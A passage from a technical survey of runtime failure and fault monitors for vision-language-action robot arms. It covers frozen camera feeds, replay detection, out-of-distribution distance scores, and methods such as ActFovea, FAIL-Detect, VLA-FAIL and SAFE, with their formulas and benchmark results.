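With a fixed camera, the monitor has to track the arm instead of the whole scene. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) estimated the six joint angles of a real Yaskawa factory arm from its outline in an overhead video and compared them with the reported angles. The method was designed to detect an attacker replaying old joint readings while the camera remains trustworthy, but the same comparison should also reveal a frozen video.

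The estimates were typically off by 2.79°, but Aftabi and colleagues could still detect a 2 mm change in the arm's path because the arm repeated the same programmed motion and a statistical model had learned the usual error at each point of the cycle. An arm run by a VLA takes a different path each time, so its monitor would probably need a wider margin. Aftabi and colleagues also set their threshold so that about 0.5% of normal frames would exceed it. At 30 frames per second, that means nine false alarms a minute, which is too many for a robot that stops at every alarm.

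### When the robot is standing still

When the arm is supposed to be still, a frozen feed matches its joint readings as well as a live one does, so the motion check can't detect the freeze until the arm moves again. By then, someone may have put a hand where the frozen image shows an empty table, and the policy will have chosen the arm's first movement from that image.

A robot can add small random movements to its commands to help check that its video is live. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) does this in secret with every command of a simulated UR5 arm. A neural network predicts how each command should change the image's embedding. A replayed recording differs from live video because it contains the response to an old random movement instead of the current one.

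In one dimension, suppose the prediction error normally has a variance of *s*², the random movements have a variance of *σ*², and one unit of movement changes the embedding by *b*. Replaying recorded images then raises the variance of the error to *s*² + 2*b*²*σ*². The factor is 2 because the recording contains an unexpected old movement and lacks the expected new one. If *b*²*σ*² equals *s*², the variance triples. Larger random movements make replays easier to detect but disturb the task more.

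The method detected 29 of 30 replays without an earlier false alarm, in a median of 1.23 seconds. Without the random movements, the same detector found none. The method also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 normal runs, which is far too often for everyday use. All of these runs involved an arm reaching for a target, so the benefit for a waiting robot is plausible but untested. The random movements could also cause a spill if the gripper is holding a full cup.

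### Comparing the cameras with each other

If the wrist camera's image moves and the fixed camera's image of the arm doesn't, one of the two is probably frozen. The joint readings can then show which one. A more precise comparison needs overlapping views, the relative positions of the cameras and a common clock. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.5 cm between two exposures taken 30 ms apart.

A policy does not reliably ignore a stale camera image. Suh and colleagues gave policies one current image and one from ten frames earlier, and checked whether the output was closer to the usual action for the current image or for the old one. The fixed camera and the wrist camera each supplied the old image in half of the tests, so a policy that always followed the current image would have followed both cameras equally often. Instead, π0.5 followed the fixed camera slightly more often while the arm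 was carrying an object, and the wrist camera more often in other phases. GR00T followed the wrist camera more often in every phase.

Agreement between cameras is also weak evidence that they work. Two cameras that share a cable or recording program can freeze at the same moment, and their old images will still match.

### ActFovea: combining the checks

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) combines most of these checks in a monitor that works with an existing policy without retraining it. The monitor receives the camera images and their timestamps, the joint and gripper positions, recent actions, and each action chunk before the robot executes it.

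For each camera, ActFovea calculates where the gripper should appear and the path it should follow. It then calculates several scores for how well the image fits this expectation:

- the distance between the expected and observed gripper positions
- the agreement between expected and observed image motion, in direction and size
- the freshness of the image, based on its timestamp, missing motion, estimated lag and similarity to earlier frames
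- the agreement between the commanded actions and the joint readings

A weighted average of these and a few other scores gives the consistency of each camera's image, and another weighted average combines the cameras. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the inconsistency *r*. The final risk score is

*R* = *β r̄* + (1 − *β*) *r* + *p*<sub>cam</sub> + *p*<sub>lag</sub> + *p*<sub>cal</sub>, limited to the range from 0 to 1

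Here *r̄* is a running average of *r*, and the three penalties are for missing camera evidence, lag and calibration errors. The constant *β* determines how much the past counts. In an invented example with *β* = 0.7, *r̄* = 0.2, *r* = 0.6, a lag penalty of 0.15 and no other penalties, the risk is 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.47.

Fixed rules then sort the evidence by type of fault. A measurable lag points to delayed video, and a disagreement between motion and joint readings points to *action drift*, a gradual deviation in the commands. ActFovea treats both faults as recoverable, as well as a pattern that covers part of the image. It tries to repair the image if necessary, gets new actions from the policy, and checks that they are smooth and point in a plausible direction. It can also slow the robot down or execute fewer actions before the next image.

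A persistently frozen feed counts as unrecoverable. Strong evidence of repeated frames, or a long enough run of stale ones, triggers a *latched hold*. The robot may make one small reverse movement, then stays still until enough fresh evidence has arrived. Without the latch, a single frame that happened to look fresh could restart the arm.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 rollouts per condition. The table compares this combination with π0 alone and two simpler safeguards.

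| Disturbance | π0 alone | ActFovea | Timestamp-only hold | More frequent replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| Pattern over part of both images | 49.3% | 90.3% | 48.5% | 32.4% |
| Both cameras three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| Action drift | 83.1% | 90.1% | 84.9% | 89.9% |

The improvement is largest with the overlaid pattern, but this test favours the method. The simulated fault mixes a fixed checker pattern into the image, so each pixel becomes (1 − *α*) × original + *α* × pattern. ActFovea estimates *α* and the pattern by comparing the image with an earlier clean one, then solves this equation for the original. For example, if the original pixel is 100, the pattern is 200 and *α* is 0.4, the degraded pixel is 140, and ActFovea recovers the original as (140 − 0.4 × 200) / 0.6 = 100. With an opaque cover, *α* is 1, so the image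 contains no information about the original. Real grease also blurs and scatters light, which this equation doesn't describe.

The result also depends on the repair. When Yu and colleagues removed the repaired images but kept the rest of the system running, the success rate with the pattern fell to 16.0%, well below that of π0 alone. The remaining safeguards probably restricted the arm without giving the policy a better image.

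The timestamp-only hold stops the robot whenever frames are too old or repeated, and lets it continue when fresh ones arrive. With a constant delay of three frames, every image is too old, so the hold stays active and no task succeeds. Without the hold, π0 succeeded in 76.2% of these rollouts, so in most cases the delay was a benign shift and the robot should not have stopped.

When the camera feed was frozen, π0 alone completed 3.05% of the tasks. ActFovea completed none, but all 2,000 of its rollouts ended in what Yu and colleagues call "timely safe failure", with an average of 2.0 small actions after detection. A version without the hold continued for an average of 259.2 actions.

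The timestamp-only hold scored 0% for timely safe failure in the same test, even though it held the robot still for 96.55% of its queries. It never switched to a final stopped state, so every rollout counted as unprotected. This is a weakness, because the robot could still move in the remaining 3.45%. However, the hold is probably less dangerous than having no monitor, even though the 0% score makes them look equally dangerous.

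The perfect "safe failure" result for frozen feeds means only that ActFovea suppressed the robot's motion in time. It does not show that the robot avoided a collision, and whether standing still is safe depends on the situation. The weights in the risk score are fixed constants that may need adjustment for another robot. Yu and colleagues chose all the disturbances themselves, and they report neither the time from the start of the freeze to the alarm nor a false alarm rate. The unchanged success rate without disturbances suggests that false alarms seldom ruined a task, although they may have slowed some down.

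### Frozen and missing images on real robots

ActFovea has only simulation results, but two groups have tested how real arms behave when their images freeze or disappear. Suh and colleagues used π0.5 to control a WidowX, a small research arm, as it put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, in nine when the fixed camera's image was black, in five when that image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was frozen. These results agree with the simulations, except that the real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when the image froze.

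Short interruptions can also make a task fail. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zip. Each time the policy planned an action chunk, it had a 10% chance of receiving no camera images. Successes fell from 14 to 2 out of 30, and the arms sometimes jumped abruptly. At that rate, a task with 20 chunks has an 88% chance of including at least one chunk planned without images. A monitor that waits for several bad images in a row would miss many of these interruptions.

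Shikada and colleagues also trained a policy to depend less on vision. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts both with and without the interruptions. But even with normal images, it failed all five attempts to close the zip, while the ordinary policy succeeded in three. Neither group tested an alarm, so it remains unknown how quickly a monitor would detect these faults on a real arm and how often it would stop the arm unnecessarily.

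## Measuring how far an image is from the training data

An image can be sharp, recent and consistent with the robot's motion but still show something that wasn't in the training data, such as a crumpled towel when every demonstration began with a flat one. To detect this, a monitor has to compare the image with that data. Monitors usually compare embeddings rather than pixels, because even a slight camera movement changes most of the pixels in a detailed scene.

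### The shared recipe

Before deployment, an engineer passes the training images through an *encoder*, a neural network that converts each image into an embedding, and builds a model of where these embeddings lie. While the robot works, the monitor passes each new image through the same encoder and scores it by its distance from the training embeddings. These methods require no examples of failure, which are slow and can be dangerous to collect on a real arm. They differ mainly in how they measure the distance.

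### Nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from the new embedding *z* to the closest of the *N* training embeddings *z*₁, …, *z*<sub>N</sub>:

score = min<sub>i</sub> ‖*z* − *z*<sub>i</sub>‖

*Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) uses a score of this kind. It stores the embeddings of all the expert demonstrations, and when the current image's distance from them passes a threshold, it adjusts the next actions to bring the robot back towards familiar states.

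The monitor has to store and search the embeddings of all the training images. For example, 100 demonstrations with 300 images each and 1,024 numbers per embedding take up about 123 MB. A single bad training image can also make the monitor miss hazards. If someone's sleeve covered the lens for one frame of a demonstration, the monitor will treat a covered lens as familiar. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest embedding instead of the nearest makes this less likely.

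### Mahalanobis distance

The *Mahalanobis distance* summarises the training embeddings by their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance is

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, the mean is (0, 0), and the training data have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. Two points at the same ordinary distance from the mean then get very different scores:

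| New embedding | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2² / 4 = 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2² / 0.25 = 16 |

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common in the training data. The second is four standard deviations away, which is very rare.

This sensitivity can also cause false alarms. If every demonstration took place under the same lamps, the embeddings probably vary little in the direction that represents brightness. A slightly dimmer room could then produce a large distance even though the policy still works well there.

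The formula also assumes that the training data form a single cloud. If half of the embeddings lie around −3 and half around 3, the mean is 0, so the monitor gives its lowest score at 0, where there are no training data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which describes a system for shop robots, avoids this by fitting several clouds and measuring the distance to the nearest one.

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to embeddings that include the robot's pose as well as camera images. Agia tried several distances on a policy's embeddings and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

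### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to imitate its output on the training data. The score is the squared difference between their outputs:

score = ‖*f*<sub>fixed</sub>(*z*) − *f*<sub>trained</sub>(*z*)‖²

The trained network has only learned to imitate the fixed one on familiar input, so it tends to make larger errors elsewhere. For example, suppose the fixed network computes sin(*x*), and the trained one has learned to approximate it with the straight line *y* = *x* from values between −0.5 and 0.5. At *x* = 0.5, the squared error is about 0.0004, but at *x* = 3 it is about 8.2. However, the trained network may happen to match the fixed one on some unfamiliar inputs, and the monitor then misses them. FIPER, a failure detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative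 Robot Policies* (2025), uses this method.

### Density from a flow model

A *flow model* learns a smooth transformation that turns the distribution of the training embeddings into a standard bell curve centred on zero. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used such a model for a score called *logpZO*. It applies the transformation to a new embedding and measures how far from zero the result *Z* lands:

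*Z* = *z* + ∫₀¹ *f*(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *t*) d*t*,  score = ‖*Z*‖²

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the embedding's position at time *t* of the transformation, and *f* is its learned velocity. The probability density of *Z* is proportional to exp(−‖*Z*‖²/2), so a higher score means a less likely embedding.

In the Mahalanobis example, a suitable transformation divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.5. This moves (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 4), so the scores are again 1 and 16. A flow model can also bend and stretch the space, so it can fit training data with a more complicated shape.

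logpZO is not quite the density of the original embedding. The full density also depends on how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around the point, which is hard to estimate when embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. Leaving this out has a cost. With clusters around −3 and 3, a symmetric transformation squeezes the gap between them and leaves 0 where it is. logpZO would then rate the empty middle as completely typical, just as the Mahalanobis distance does, while the full density would be low there.

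### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues built logpZO into *FAIL-Detect*, a framework that scores each observation and then compares the score with a threshold that changes over the course of the task. An observation combines image features with the robot's joint and gripper readings. Both stages use only successful rollouts. The policies were smaller than VLAs, and each had learned a single task.

In simulation, the arms placed a nut on a peg, moved a can, assembled a tool frame and passed a hammer from one arm to the other. To create unfamiliar input, the researchers raised the main camera by 10 cm partway through the task. With one type of policy, this reduced the success rate from 90% to 63% on the nut task and from 98% to 84% on the can task. They also tested two real arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions were a crumpled towel next to a spatula when folding,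 and a green towel instead of a white or grey one when wiping.

The researchers compared nine scores. They measured accuracy mainly as the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, so random guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These averages are optimistic, because an engineer has to choose a score before knowing which one will work best.

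logpZO did best overall. It had the highest accuracy in 10 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 5 of 12 on the real arms. Random network distillation came first in 4 of the 16. logpZO was also among the three fastest scores at detecting failures in 7 of 8 simulated settings. It took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, a score that checks whether 256 sampled plans agree with earlier ones.

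The comparison may favour logpZO, though. Half of the 16 comparisons used a weighted accuracy, which multiplies the true-positive rate by the share of rollouts that succeed. If 90% succeed, a monitor that raises an alarm on every rollout gets a weighted accuracy of 90%. Xu and colleagues note that logpZO did particularly well on this measure, while random network distillation had a better balance between detecting failures and avoiding false alarms. A robot that stops at every alarm might therefore work better with random network distillation.

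When the researchers set the thresholds in familiar conditions, some scores raised an alarm on every real rollout with an unfamiliar starting condition. Many of these alarms were false, since the arms still succeeded in 58% of these folding rollouts and 40% of the wiping ones. The learned scores also sometimes responded more to simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the images, so a monitor that uses them could miss a camera fault as long as the gripper readings looked normal.

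### The same distances on VLAs

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compared the four kinds of distance on embeddings taken from inside VLAs just before the policy outputs its actions. They gave every method examples of both failures and successes. The table gives unweighted accuracy, as it does for FAIL-Detect, first for tasks the monitor had data from and then for new tasks.

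| Test | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Random network distillation | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 75.8% / 63.9% | 67.0% / 51.3% | 52.6% / 50.9% | 65.8% / 54.5% |
| π0, LIBERO | 58.0% / 62.3% | 78.8% / 63.4% | 70.6% / 52.0% | 78.6% / 68.1% |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 53.5% / 70.4% | 63.7% / 61.1% | 62.8% / 55.1% | 61.8% / 67.4% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 67.4% / 65.8% | 68.3% / 68.1% | 51.7% / 54.7% | 69.9% / 66.0% |
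| π0.5, real arm, toy kitchen | 69.3% / 64.4% | 77.9% / 63.0% | 67.9% / 61.5% | 89.5% / 83.7% |

logpZO has the highest average on both known and new tasks, but each of the other methods except random network distillation wins somewhere. Random network distillation is often close to guessing, although it did well in FAIL-Detect. Most scores are lower on new tasks, probably because a new task produces unfamiliar embeddings even when the robot is doing it correctly. An engineer who gives a VLA a new instruction may therefore need to recalibrate the monitor.

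### VLA-FAIL: distance inside the policy

*VLA-FAIL*, a June 2026 preprint by Seligmann and colleagues, combines a Mahalanobis distance computed inside the policy with a check on whether successive plans agree. The method doesn't need failure data or a second large network.

The distance is computed from the policy's *last-layer features*, the numbers that its final layer converts into actions. Each of the *H* actions in a chunk has its own list of 1,024 features. The policies in the tests start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action chunk, so the same image can produce different features at each query. VLA-FAIL avoids this by always using the same noise sample and reading the features at the first refinement step, where the policy's input is normally pure noise anyway.

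For each position *s* in the chunk, VLA-FAIL calculates a mean *μ*<sub>s</sub> and a covariance matrix *Σ*<sub>s</sub> from the training data. If *f*<sub>s</sub> is the new feature list at that position, the score is the largest squared distance over all positions:

score = max<sub>s</sub> (*f*<sub>s</sub> − *μ*<sub>s</sub>)ᵀ (*Σ*<sub>s</sub> + *λI*)⁻¹ (*f*<sub>s</sub> − *μ*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the tiny constant *λ* ensures the matrix is invertible. Separate statistics for each position make sense because actions further in the future are harder to predict and may need different features.

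### VLA-FAIL: agreement between plans

The unexecuted rest of an old chunk covers the same period as the start of the new one. If the two plans disagree, the policy has changed its mind. VLA-FAIL calls its measure of this *action chunk consistency*, although a higher score means less consistency:

disagreement = (1/*D*) Σ<sub>d</sub> (1/*v*<sub>d</sub>) × (mean difference between the two plans along axis *d*)

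The plans give the gripper's position along *D* = 3 axes. The range *v*<sub>d</sub> is how far the new plan moves the gripper along axis *d* during the overlap. It has a lower limit so that an almost motionless arm doesn't get a huge score. If the plans differ by 1 cm along one axis, that axis adds 0.1 to the sum when the gripper is moving 10 cm along it, but 0.5 when the gripper is moving only 2 cm.

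A policy may change its plan once for a good reason, so VLA-FAIL smooths the result over time:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × current disagreement

Smoothing the disagreement score makes the alarm slower. If the disagreement jumps from zero to a constant level, the smoothed score takes seven queries to pass half of that level. In most of the real tasks the arm executed ten actions per query, so it would carry out about 70 actions before then. The distance score needs no smoothing, so it can react at the first query after the scene changes. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

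### AUCPDT: rewarding early alarms

Seligmann and colleagues introduced *AUCPDT* (the area under the penalised detection time curve), a measure that, unlike AUROC, rewards early alarms. They scale time in each rollout to run from 0 to 1. The *penalised detection time* (PDT) of a failed rollout is the time of its first alarm, or 1 if there is none. For example, if three rollouts fail and the monitor first raises an alarm at 0.2 in one, at 0.4 in another and never in the third, the average PDT is (0.2 + 0.4 + 1)/3 = 0.53.

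A monitor that always raises an alarm immediately would have a perfect PDT of 0, so the measure also has to consider precision. Each threshold gives one precision *P* and one average PDT. After removing thresholds that are worse than another on both counts, the researchers sort the rest by precision and add up

AUCPDT = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*P*<sub>k</sub> − *P*<sub>k−1</sub>) × PDT<sub>k</sub>

The sum runs over precisions from the failure rate, which is the precision of a monitor that always raises an alarm, to 1. A lower AUCPDT is better. For example, suppose half of all rollouts fail, and the PDT is 0.3 for precisions from 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.6 for precisions from 0.8 to 1. AUCPDT is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.21.

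These values are easy to misread without the policy's success rate. A useless monitor has a PDT of 1 throughout, so its AUCPDT equals that success rate. An AUCPDT of 0.20 is therefore very good if the policy succeeds 90% of the time but nearly worthless if it succeeds 21% of the time. Dividing AUCPDT by the success rate gives the average PDT, which is easier to compare between tasks.

### How well VLA-FAIL works

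Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with π0.5 and the smaller policy X-VLA. The six real tasks were stacking two small blocks, putting red cubes in a drawer, stacking cups, moving a carrot in a toy kitchen, standing one T-shaped object on another, and putting a cup in a toy mixer. They also ran more than 2,000 rollouts on each of LIBERO-Plus's four groups of tasks.

The table shows AUCPDT, with the worst possible value in brackets, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR measures detection regardless of timing. Its best value is 1, and random guessing gives a value roughly equal to the failure rate.

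| Task | X-VLA: AUPR | X-VLA: AUCPDT | π0.5: AUPR | π0.5: AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.86 | 0.25 (0.46) | 0.81 | 0.27 (0.56) |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.22 (0.71) | 0.68 | 0.47 (0.72) |
| Cups | 0.93 | 0.28 (0.53) | 0.63 | 0.49 (0.69) |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.21 (0.55) | 0.74 | 0.28 (0.47) |
| T-shapes | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.21) | 0.96 | 0.10 (0.32) |
| Mixer | 0.97 | 0.11 (0.34) | 0.79 | 0.27 (0.64) |
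| LIBERO-Plus: objects | 0.94 | 0.14 (0.63) | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.88) |
| LIBERO-Plus: positions | 0.92 | 0.18 (0.67) | 0.76 | 0.52 (0.90) |
| LIBERO-Plus: goals | 0.94 | 0.20 (0.66) | 0.79 | 0.39 (0.79) |
| LIBERO-Plus: long tasks | 0.94 | 0.19 (0.59) | 0.79 | 0.39 (0.77) |

VLA-FAIL works less well with π0.5 than with X-VLA. Its AUPR is lower partly because π0.5 usually fails less often, but it also detects failures later. On the drawer task, the average PDT is 31% of the rollout for X-VLA and 65% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Plus's object tasks, the averages are 22% and 68%.

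With thresholds based on 100 successful rollouts per task group, the distance score detected every X-VLA failure on LIBERO-Plus but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's. Adding the check on plans raised the share of π0.5's failures detected to between 78% and 94%, but 21% to 52% of the alarms were false. π0.5 fails less often on these tasks, so its internal state may look more ordinary during the failures that remain.

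On the real arm, the thresholds came from only 20 successful rollouts, so one unusual rollout could shift them a lot. The distance score detected 3% of π0.5's failures on the blocks task and 1% in the kitchen, while the combination detected 82% and 89%. With the mixer, the combination detected only 33% of failures. With the drawer, it detected 69% but also interrupted 33% of the successful rollouts.

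Raising an alarm when either score is high can also make the results worse. For π0.5 in the kitchen, adding the distance to the check on plans worsened the AUCPDT from 0.17 to 0.28. The combination is still a sensible default, because the distance did better on other tasks, such as the drawer, and an engineer may not know which kind of failure to expect.

About 40% of the real test rollouts started with an unfamiliar layout, such as extra blocks or a mixer in a new place, and the policies failed in most of these. A monitor can score well on such a test just by flagging unfamiliar layouts. It would probably score worse in a workshop where most changes are harmless.

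VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal. For example, a policy may confidently stop too early or ignore part of its instruction. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and should not be the only protection for people near the robot.

The monitor's main practical advantage is speed. On an RTX 5090, a powerful consumer graphics card, it increases the time per query from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA. Preparing the statistics takes about 70 minutes and is done once for each training set.

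### Features matter more than the formula

Seligmann and colleagues also tried random network distillation and logpZO on the same last-layer features. With π0.5, the average AUCPDT over the six real tasks was 0.33 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.35 for random network distillation and 0.33 for logpZO. With X-VLA, all three averages were between 0.20 and 0.21. The two alternatives took more than twice as long to prepare, so the Mahalanobis distance seems the best to try first.

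Changing the features made a much larger difference. Random network distillation's AUCPDT with π0.5 rose from 0.35 to 0.51 when it used features with random noise from all refinement steps. Using one mean and covariance for all positions in the chunk raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUCPDT for X-VLA in the kitchen from 0.20 to 0.42.

### The policy's encoder or a separate one

The policy's own embedding reflects what the policy reacts to. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* argues that training makes a policy's encoder emphasise differences that matter for control and compress the rest, so a large distance is a sign that the policy will probably fail. The argument concerns an encoder for the robot's joint readings, but it should also apply to images. If a new tablecloth doesn't affect the policy, it should hardly change the embedding, so it shouldn't cause a false alarm.

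However, the encoder may also discard information that matters for safety. Suppose that none of the demonstrations included a person's hand near the gripper. Nothing in training then required the policy to represent hands, so its embedding may barely change when one appears. The policy would continue as usual, and a monitor that uses the same embedding might not raise an alarm.

A separate encoder doesn't miss the same details as the policy. Engineers usually choose a general-purpose encoder trained on millions of varied pictures. It is more likely than the policy to represent the hand, but also more likely to represent the new tablecloth.

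There is little direct evidence on which encoder is better for robot arms. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) used both kinds to find familiar images that resembled the robot's current view, so that the policy could act on those instead. Both worked with a new background. With new objects, the robot swept up rubbish in only about a third of attempts with either encoder, and it never put an object in a cup. The paper didn't test alarms, but its results suggest that a general-purpose encoder isn't enough by itself to handle unfamiliar objects.

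### Fog, darkness, glare and rain on the lens

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) report separate results for several kinds of degraded input. They passed normal street images through general-purpose encoders and fitted a flow model to the embeddings. The table shows the share of degraded images missed with each of three encoders when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of normal images.

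| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog, artificial | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense fog, artificial | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Lens flare, artificial | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Raindrops on the lens, artificial | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Night, real | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Fog, real | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Rain, real | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Snow, real | 4% | 3% | 28% |

The choice of encoder greatly affects how many degraded images go undetected. Grounding DINO, which was trained to find objects from written descriptions, misses 5% of the images with lens flare, while DINOv2 misses 80%. DINOv2's training encourages similar embeddings for altered versions of the same picture, which helps it recognise objects but probably makes it less able to detect degradation.

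Keser and colleagues also tested detectors that use the internal features of the driving network itself, which labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A nearest-neighbour score on these features had an AUROC of 0.57 for dense fog and 0.42 for raindrops, which is worse than guessing. Another detector for the same network, which also uses the network's gradients, reached 0.98 and 0.99 on the same faults. The network had therefore kept information about the faults that the nearest-neighbour score did not pick up. An engineer who gets poor results from a policy's embedding should try another score or layer before adding a second encoder.

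The driving network also did worse on unfamiliar images, but only somewhat. On street scenes from India, the average overlap between its predicted regions and the correct ones was 43.6% for all images and 49.4% for the most familiar quarter. A monitor that accepted only that quarter would reject many usable images to gain 5.8 percentage points.

Some detectors that work well on new objects are bad at detecting camera problems. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that leading detectors of unfamiliar content did badly on real photographs taken under different lighting and camera settings. Good results on unfamiliar objects therefore don't show that a monitor will detect a dark image.

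### Blur and blocked lenses

Keser and colleagues' tests don't include blur or a fully blocked lens. Raindrops come closest to a blocked lens, but most of the street stays visible between them. The LIBERO-Plus results for VLA-FAIL don't show the effect of blur or a blocked lens either, because they combine camera faults with changes to objects, layouts and instructions.

*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) shows that a network can recognise blur and darkness reliably when it is built to handle them. The system chooses between several repair networks for each image from a real arm's two cameras. For each condition (clean, motion-blurred, dark or noisy), it chose the same network every time, with one exception in 11,688 decisions. The repair takes about 2.5 ms per step. Without it, under one level of motion blur, the policy succeeded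 in only 1 of 20 attempts at a cube task and 2 of 20 at a cup task. However, software added the blur, darkness and noise, so a real greasy fingerprint could be much harder to classify.

Engineers can make the missing measurements for their own robot by adding blur, darkness and covered areas of increasing size to images recorded during successful rollouts, then running both the policy and the monitor on the results. If the planned actions barely change, the distance should be low. If the actions change a lot while the distance stays low, the monitor fails to detect a fault that affects the policy, and they need another encoder or one of the simpler image checks to cover it.

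## Predicting failure from the policy's internal state and actions

A *failure predictor* estimates whether the current attempt will fail, whereas an embedding's distance from the training data shows how unfamiliar an image is. Some predictors are small networks trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. Others need no examples of failure and detect signs of trouble in the policy's behaviour, such as plans that keep changing.

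A predictor trained on labelled failures can learn to ignore a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, and still flag a slipping cup. But someone has to collect the failures, and the network may learn anything that happens to distinguish them from the successes. This is a particular problem with camera faults, because the fault is often the most obvious difference between the failed and successful runs.

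### SAFE: a small network on the policy's hidden state

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a small network on VLA's *hidden state*, the numbers the policy computes just before it outputs its actions. Each training rollout has a single label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark the moment when things started to go wrong. In the simpler of two versions, the network *g* turns the hidden state *e* at each query into one number. The function *σ* squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the running total:

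*s*<sub>t</sub> = *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>2</sub>)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*<sub>t</sub>))

Training pushes the score, a running total of the network's outputs, up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 at each of the first ten queries, and then the gripper drops a cup and the output jumps to 0.9 and stays there. The score is 1.0 after ten queries and 5.5 after fifteen. It can't fall, even if the robot picks the cup back up. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory, whose score can also fall. Both versions add less than 1 ms per query.

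Differences in rollout length can make such a predictor look better than it is. LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot completes the task, but a failing robot continues until the time limit. A predictor that only counted steps would therefore give every failure a higher final score than any success, for an AUROC of 1. Gu and colleagues avoid this by comparing all rollouts of a task at the timestep when the shortest one ends.

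The table shows the AUROC first for tasks the network had trained on and then for new tasks. The nearest-neighbour method also uses failures, because it compares the distance to successful rollouts with the distance to failed ones. SimplerEnv is a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups.

| Test | SAFE, running total | SAFE, LSTM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
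| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.70 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.60 |

SAFE is usually a little better than nearest neighbours, but not always. The real-arm test used 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts, and treated three of the tasks as new. The best AUROC on the new tasks was only 0.64. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were so varied that their failures had little in common.

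When π0-FAST ran on LIBERO, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after just one time step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflected a difficult task or starting layout rather than a mistake by the robot. Such a warning is useful before work starts, but it isn't evidence that SAFE would notice a camera fault halfway through a task. None of these tests deliberately degraded the images.

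### STAC and Sentinel: changing plans and lack of progress

A policy's plans can provide a warning of failure without needing labelled examples. VLA-FAIL compares consecutive plans, but these may differ for a harmless reason. For example, a policy that generates plans partly at random may plan to pass a cup on the left and then on the right when both routes are equally good.

*STAC*, from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by sampling many plans at each query. It then compares the whole set with the set from the previous query over the period that both cover. One suitable measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. If *a* and *a*′ are plans from the earlier set, and *b* and *b*′ are plans from the new one, its square is

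mean of *k*(*a*, *a*′) + mean of *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × mean of *k*(*a*, *b*)

Here *k* is a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and approaches 0 for very different ones, such as exp(−distance²/2). In an invented example, let −2 stand for passing the cup on the left and 2 for passing it on the right:

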